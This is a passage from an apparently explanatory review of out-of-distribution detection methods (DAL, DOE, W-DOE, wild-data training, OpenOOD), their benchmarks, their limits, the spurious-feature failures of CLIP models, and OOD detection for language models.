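Here $R(\hat\theta)$ is the expected loss on ID data and unseen outliers together, $W$ is the distance between the auxiliary and unseen outliers, and $L$ limits how much the outlier loss can change per unit of distance. More training images reduce the sampling error, but they don't change $W$ if they come from the same source.

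DAL trains on the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers. The term for the gap then shrinks to $\lambda L\max(W-\rho,\,0)$, but the first term becomes the best loss achievable against the worst outliers in the ball, and that loss rises with $\rho$.

*W-DOE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation in which each input is a single number. ID inputs are spread around −2.5, unseen outliers around 0.5 and auxiliary outliers around 3.5, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so $W=3$. The table below adds the simplifying assumptions that the worst distribution in the ball is the auxiliary one moved by $\rho$ towards the ID data, and that the detector flags everything above the midpoint between that distribution and the ID data.

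| $\rho$ | $\max(W-\rho,0)$ | Cut-off | Unseen outliers accepted | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 50% | almost none |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 16% | almost none |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | almost none | 16% |

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 reduces the gap term by a third, and raising it to 3 eliminates the term. Larger values only make the detector worse. At $\rho=5$ it flags 16% of normal inputs, and at $\rho=6$ the worst "outliers" coincide with the in-distribution data, so no detector could separate them.

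The bound is also pessimistic about some gaps, since a detector may fail when $W$ is large but doesn't always. Outliers centred on 6.5 are also 3 away from the auxiliary ones, but they lie on the side farther from the ID data, so even the original cut-off of 0.5 catches nearly all of them.

### How DAL searches the ball

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so DAL cannot check them one by one. A known duality theorem turns the problem into a separate search for each outlier, which may move to where the network is more confident but pays a price $\gamma$ for every unit of distance:

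$$\max_p\;\ell_{\text{OE}}\big(h(e(x)+p)\big)-\gamma\lVert p\rVert_1$$

The function $e$ turns the image $x$ into internal features, $h$ turns features into logits, and $p$ is the movement. At each training step, DAL starts from a tiny random $p$ for every outlier in the batch and takes ten gradient steps to increase this expression. It then raises $\gamma$ if the average movement was longer than $\rho$ and lowers it otherwise. Finally, DAL updates the network to classify the ID images correctly and make unconfident predictions from the moved features.

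The published pseudo-code appears to have two misprints. It adds $p$ to the image during the search, whereas the text adds it to the features. It also swaps the minimum and maximum in the rule that keeps $\gamma$ between 0 and its upper limit. As printed, the rule would set $\gamma$ to 0 at every step, which would remove the penalty on movement.

The theorem does not certify a detector trained this way. Choosing $\rho$ from the theory requires knowing $W$, which takes a sample of the unseen outliers. Wang and colleagues instead tuned $\rho$ on validation data held out from the ID and auxiliary sets, trying values from 0.01 to 100 and settling on 10. The radius $\rho$ also applies to features, whose scale changes as the network trains, and ten gradient steps may miss the worst case. On CIFAR-100, training could fail when Wang and colleagues combined $\rho=100$ with large search steps, and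 a radius of 0.5 avoided the problem.

In the paper's tests, DAL lowered average FPR95 relative to outlier exposure, from 4.67% to 2.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.14% to 29.68% on CIFAR-100. Both methods used the MSP score, so the comparison is cleaner than the main one for DOE. DOE's advantage was much smaller in these tests. The CIFAR-100 gain came mostly from house numbers and the iSUN scenes. On LSUN, another set of scenes, FPR95 fell only from 16.30% to 16.05%.

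A harder test uses CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as unseen outliers. DAL lowered FPR95 from 29.40% to 25.45%, which means it still accepts about a quarter of these near-OOD images. AUROC rose only from 94.20% to 94.34%.

The auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR tests came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive images and labels. An engineer starting now needs another source, and the results may not hold for that source.

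### W-DOE: limiting the search

W-DOE, the journal version of DOE, uses Tiny ImageNet for its CIFAR tests and combines the two earlier ideas. It perturbs the weights as DOE does, but Wang and colleagues now blame DOE's unlimited search for making training unstable. They add a penalty on how far the perturbation moves each outlier's features:

$$\max_P\;\text{regret}(x;\,\theta+\alpha P)-\gamma\,\big\lVert e(x;\theta)-e(x;\theta+\alpha P)\big\rVert^2$$

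All outliers share one perturbation, because finding a separate one for each would take too much computation. The penalty weight $\gamma$ is fixed at 4 for CIFAR and 5 for ImageNet, so the algorithm doesn't use the theorem's radius $\rho$. The bound has the same gap term as DAL's.

The paper compares the three methods over five runs, with MaxLogit for all of them. The table gives the mean FPR95 and standard deviation.

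| ID data | Outlier exposure | DOE | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.02 ± 0.13% | 5.60 ± 0.28% | 4.77 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.17 ± 0.25% | 26.48 ± 0.98% | 23.55 ± 0.94% |

These figures support the claim that W-DOE detects outliers better than DOE, but they hardly support the claim that it is more stable, since the standard deviations are almost the same and both methods' results vary more than those of outlier exposure. The paper's introduction gives gains over outlier exposure of 8.33 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.27 on CIFAR-100, much larger than the 1.25 and 11.62 points in this like-for-like comparison. For ImageNet, the paper gives a gain of 24.55 points.

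Wang and colleagues also tested W-DOE on chest X-rays. In one setting, the classifier learned to recognise enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs, with fractures as the outliers. W-DOE did best, but most of the methods performed rather poorly.

These methods all build on outlier exposure and may share one of its drawbacks. In an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure made a ResNet-18 better at detecting new classes but worse at classifying known classes under covariate shift. An engineer should therefore check that a classifier trained with DOE or DAL still recognises the truck in heavy snow.

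### Learning from wild data

A deployed classifier constantly receives unlabeled mixtures of normal inputs and real outliers, which researchers call wild data. According to *LoD* (2025), wild data are attractive because they cost nothing to collect and reflect the outliers the detector will face. If conditions stay the same, the gap between the outliers used in training and those met later largely disappears.

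Plain outlier exposure would treat the whole mixture as outliers, including the horses. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a constrained objective. The method flags as much of the wild data as it can while staying within set limits on how often it flags known ID images and how often it misclassifies them. A detector that flagged every horse in the mixture would also flag the labelled horses and exceed the first limit.

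The W-DOE paper simulates wild data by mixing ID images into the auxiliary outliers. These are its FPR95 values for CIFAR-10:

| ID share of the "outliers" | Outlier exposure | Katz-Samuels and colleagues | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.51% | 36.57% | 30.82% |
| 20% | 43.22% | 36.54% | 34.82% |
| 30% | 47.58% | 37.65% | 42.16% |
| 40% | 50.71% | 43.10% | 51.81% |
| 50% | 56.51% | 47.85% | 60.87% |

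W-DOE performs best when the contamination is light. According to the paper's text, it still beats outlier exposure at higher shares, but it does worse than outlier exposure at 40% and 50%. This is probably because searching for outliers with high regret favours those on which the network is confident, such as the hidden horses.

The dataset labels in this comparison may be swapped. The paper reports an FPR95 of only 9.13% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 at a 10% share, but the same method scored about 35% with clean outliers, and CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset everywhere else. If so, the point at which W-DOE falls behind is a CIFAR-100 result.

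Hu, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address contamination in *On the Two Facets to Conquer Wild Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their first method repeatedly re-estimates during training whether each wild image is ID or OOD, so that a horse in the mixture need not count as an outlier. The second works on the distribution as a whole, resampling the wild data to remove the part that matches the known ID distribution. They combine the two, prove guarantees for each, and report better results than competing methods across a range of wild settings.

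Both remedies have to separate ID from OOD images before the detector is finished, which is the problem the detector is meant to solve. They are most likely to make mistakes on near-OOD images. If the resampling discards an image of a pickup truck because it resembles the "truck" class, the detector loses one of its most useful training examples.

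## Testing a detector and judging what it adds to safety

A published FPR95 depends on the test as well as the detector. In the DOE paper, Wang and colleagues report that DOE lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 20.30 points compared with outlier exposure. When they reran DOE for the DAL paper, the reduction was only 2.19 points.

| CIFAR-100 | DOE paper | DAL paper |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary outliers | Tiny ImageNet | 80 Million Tiny Images |
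| FPR95, outlier exposure | 45.68% | 43.14% |
| FPR95, DOE | 25.38% | 40.95% |
| FPR95, MSP | 76.73% | 78.61% |
| FPR95, nearest neighbour (KNN) | 50.24% | 59.62% |

The DOE and DAL papers use the same network architecture, pre-train it in the same way and take test outliers from the same five collections. They differ most visibly in their auxiliary outliers. DOE's suggested settings come from tests with Tiny ImageNet and may not suit the collection used in the DAL paper. The scores also differ, because the DOE paper's comparison mixes MaxLogit and MSP, whereas the DAL paper uses MSP by default and otherwise follows each competitor's suggested set-up.

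None of this explains the last two rows. MSP and KNN never use auxiliary outliers, yet KNN is nine points worse in the DAL paper, so something else must also differ. In the W-DOE paper's later comparison, which used MaxLogit for both methods, DOE's gain was 8.7 points. An engineer can expect DOE to help, but can't predict the size of the gain from any of the three figures.

The two papers also report conflicting near-OOD results. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, DOE lowered FPR95 from 53.55% to 41.55% in the DOE paper, but in the DAL paper it was slightly worse than outlier exposure, at 29.75% against 29.40%. CIFAR-100 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. Wang and colleagues removed images whose labels match ID classes, but mention no similar check against the test classes. Photographs of bicycles, for example, may therefore have been among both the auxiliary and the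 test outliers, which would make the test easier for every method that trains on outliers.

### What a common benchmark adds

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, built a shared benchmark to remove such differences. It has four main safeguards:

- Engineers tune settings on separate validation outliers, whose classes do not appear in the test. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet.
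- Auxiliary and test outliers share no classes. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which made part of the task ordinary classification.
- Near-OOD and far-OOD results are separate. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.
- An additional "full-spectrum" test adds covariate-shifted images of known classes, which the detector should accept.

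For CIFAR, the auxiliary outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that are related to CIFAR classes.

OpenOOD treats OOD inputs as the positive class, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, so its FPR95 is not comparable with Wang's. The table gives AUROC for outlier exposure, MSP and the best post-hoc method in each test. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

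| ID data | Outliers | MSP | Best post-hoc method | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 90.64% (KNN) | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 93.48% (ViM) | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 81.05% (MaxLogit) | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 82.92% (relative Mahalanobis) | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 83.69% (temperature scaling) | 84.84% |
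| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 93.90% (ASH) | 89.02% |

Outlier exposure performs best on every near-OOD test, even though the comparison favours post-hoc methods by using the best of them, which nobody could identify beforehand. On far-OOD data it performs best only for CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-200 it does worse than MSP. Zhang and colleagues conclude that auxiliary outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. The large gain on CIFAR-100 fits this conclusion, because the auxiliary photographs are similar to those in Tiny ImageNet even though the classes differ.

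No method is best in every setting. ASH, which prunes and adjusts a network's internal activations, has the best far-OOD AUROC on the full ImageNet, at 95.74%, but scores only 78.49% on CIFAR-10, well below MSP. It also does much worse on transformers than on the convolutional networks it was designed for. The main comparison includes neither DOE nor DAL. An engineer could test both on the benchmark, since all the code is public, and the results would be more informative than either paper's own numbers.

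The full-spectrum test is the hardest. For most methods, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points, and for MSP it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. Detectors often flag the truck in heavy snow along with the bicycle. Zhang and colleagues count flagging the truck as a mistake, and it is also one under Wang's definition. But including the shifted images also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76.18% to 54.35%, so some of the unwanted flags would have stopped wrong answers.

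### Whether classifiers can answer the question at all

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of an ICML 2025 position paper, Yucen Lily Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues argue that a better benchmark does not help if the scores measure the wrong thing. A classifier learns whatever separates its known classes, but its training does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

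In one experiment, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped almost completely. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

Confidence reflects how sure the network is about which known label to assign, so a normal photograph that contains two known objects may get a low score, and an unknown object may get a high one. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on confidence or logits had an average FPR95 above 60%, as Wang defines the metric.

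Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images to estimate how much better any detector could do. Even with features from a very large model, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult ImageNet test. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might find differences that this one missed. Still, the result shows that some outliers are hard to separate from ID images even after training on examples of them.

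In the paper, outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes, but this gain did not extend to handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the auxiliary photographs. It also reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the network is still the wrong kind of model, because it can only output the known classes.

Adding an "anything else" class doesn't solve the problem either. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

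A defender of outlier exposure can accept much of this objection, because it is strongest against detectors that train only on ID data. The learnability results of Fang and colleagues show that such detectors cannot work in general. Auxiliary outliers can teach the network new distinctions, such as the one between cats and dogs. How well this works depends on the outlier gap, which DOE and DAL are designed to reduce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also finds that detectors trained on labelled ID and OOD data tend to do better than others, provided that the labels are accurate and the data have good coverage. A factory that photographs the same few products every day can come close to meeting these conditions, but a car on public roads cannot.

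The defender can also point out that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a near-OOD benchmark that included a class from the training data among its "outliers". Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. An AUROC far below 50% means the detector usually rates outliers as more normal than the normal inputs, which is a good reason to check the labels before blaming the method. But correcting the labels doesn't answer the objection of Li, Lu and colleagues, who found failures on clean benchmarks too.

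### From FPR95 to a working system

FPR95 doesn't account for how often outliers occur, which largely determines how a detector performs in practice. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has the 25.38% FPR95 reported in the DOE paper. The detector catches about 75 of the 100 outliers and misses about 25. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs, or 495. Only 75 of the 570 flagged inputs, about 13%, are actually outliers.

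| Share of inputs that are OOD | Outliers caught | Outliers missed | Normal inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 75 | 25 | 495 | 13% |
| 10% | 746 | 254 | 450 | 62% |

If 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution, outlier exposure, with an FPR95 of 45.68%, would be right in 10% of its flags. A perfect detector, with an FPR95 of zero, would be right in only 17%, because the threshold flags one normal input in 20 whatever the method.

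Accepting 99% of normal inputs instead would reduce the false alarms to 99. If the detector still caught half the outliers, about a third of the inputs it flagged would be outliers. FPR95 doesn't measure how many it would catch at that threshold, so an engineer has to measure this directly. They should also measure false alarms on data from the place of deployment. The 5% false alarm rate holds only if normal inputs there resemble those used to set the threshold. The first snow of winter, for example, could raise it sharply.

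Whether 570 flags are too many depends on how much effort it takes to review them and how much harm the reviews prevent. If a radiologist spends a minute on each flagged scan, the reviews take nine and a half hours. They are worthwhile if the benefit of catching one outlier outweighs the effort of 7.6 reviews, which is plausible when the alternative is a missed disease but not when it is a mislabelled holiday photo. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 87% of flagged cases may also start to approve them without looking carefully.

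A car has less time. If it checks ten video frames a second and flags 5% of normal frames, it will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Handing control to the driver each time would itself be dangerous. The car could slow down while it gathers more evidence, or it could wait for several flags in a row, though errors on neighbouring frames are likely to be related. Testing the detector alone doesn't measure the effects of these choices, so the car's safety case has to include tests of the detector and the car's response together.

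### Wrong answers on known classes

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss many wrong answers, because classifiers also make mistakes on classes they know. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies such mistakes in CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. CLIP can classify an animal without special training by comparing a photograph of it with phrases such as "A photo of a vulture".

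The researchers collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on every class and kept the classes where its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on "easy" backgrounds and 5,926 on "hard" ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

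| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |

The first row exaggerates the problem, because the researchers used the model in that row to choose the photographs. The drops in the other rows are better evidence that the weakness is general. Larger models and more carefully filtered data, such as DataComp-1B, reduced the drop, while more data alone did little. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were less affected, though this too may partly reflect how the researchers chose the photographs.

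Later work disputes the explanation. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for some CLIP models, the gap stayed nearly the same when a method called OCCAM isolated the animal from its background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. The models in the earlier study are also old, and it didn't measure the error rates of current ones. It is still good evidence that a classifier can do well on familiar pictures of a class and badly on others.

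By Wang's definition, the detector should accept an image of a polar bear on grass because it still shows a polar bear, even when the classifier gives the wrong species. Catching such errors requires tests under covariate shift and a separate estimate of whether each answer is correct.

### Language models

The same methods can flag unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* (2026) applies them to language models that summarise documents. Its detector computes a squared distance $d^2$ between a text's internal features and those of the training data, then converts it into a probability that the text is ID:

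$$p(\text{ID})=e^{-d^2}$$

A squared distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 90%, and a squared distance of 3 gives 5%. One version trains only on ID texts, and its AUROC ranged from 93.53% to 98.89% on four test sets. Another version also trains on auxiliary outliers, such as web pages from the large C4 dataset, and learns to place them far from the ID texts. This version has the same outlier gap as an image detector, because web pages may not resemble the unusual documents that users submit.

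Another result on text is much worse. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence-based detectors then wrongly accepted more than 92% of examples from QNLI, a dataset for a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. They also accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, but that is correct by Wang's definition, because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data.

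A detector could flag a legal contract given to a summariser trained on news stories, when human review would be sensible. The detector would not reveal an invented quotation in the summary of an ordinary news story, because the input is familiar. Finding that error requires comparing the summary with its source.

The same limit applies to deliberate misuse. A request for a phishing email may look much like thousands of harmless requests for help with writing, so a detector is unlikely to flag it. It would also miss a model that behaves badly on ordinary tasks. Developers need other safeguards for these cases, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what it does.

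An attacker may also target the detector. Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs can easily defeat existing methods, and that detectors that store features of the training data, such as KNN, may expose private information. The outliers in most benchmarks are ordinary photographs that were not designed to fool a detector, so a low FPR95 on them is no evidence that a detector can withstand an attack.
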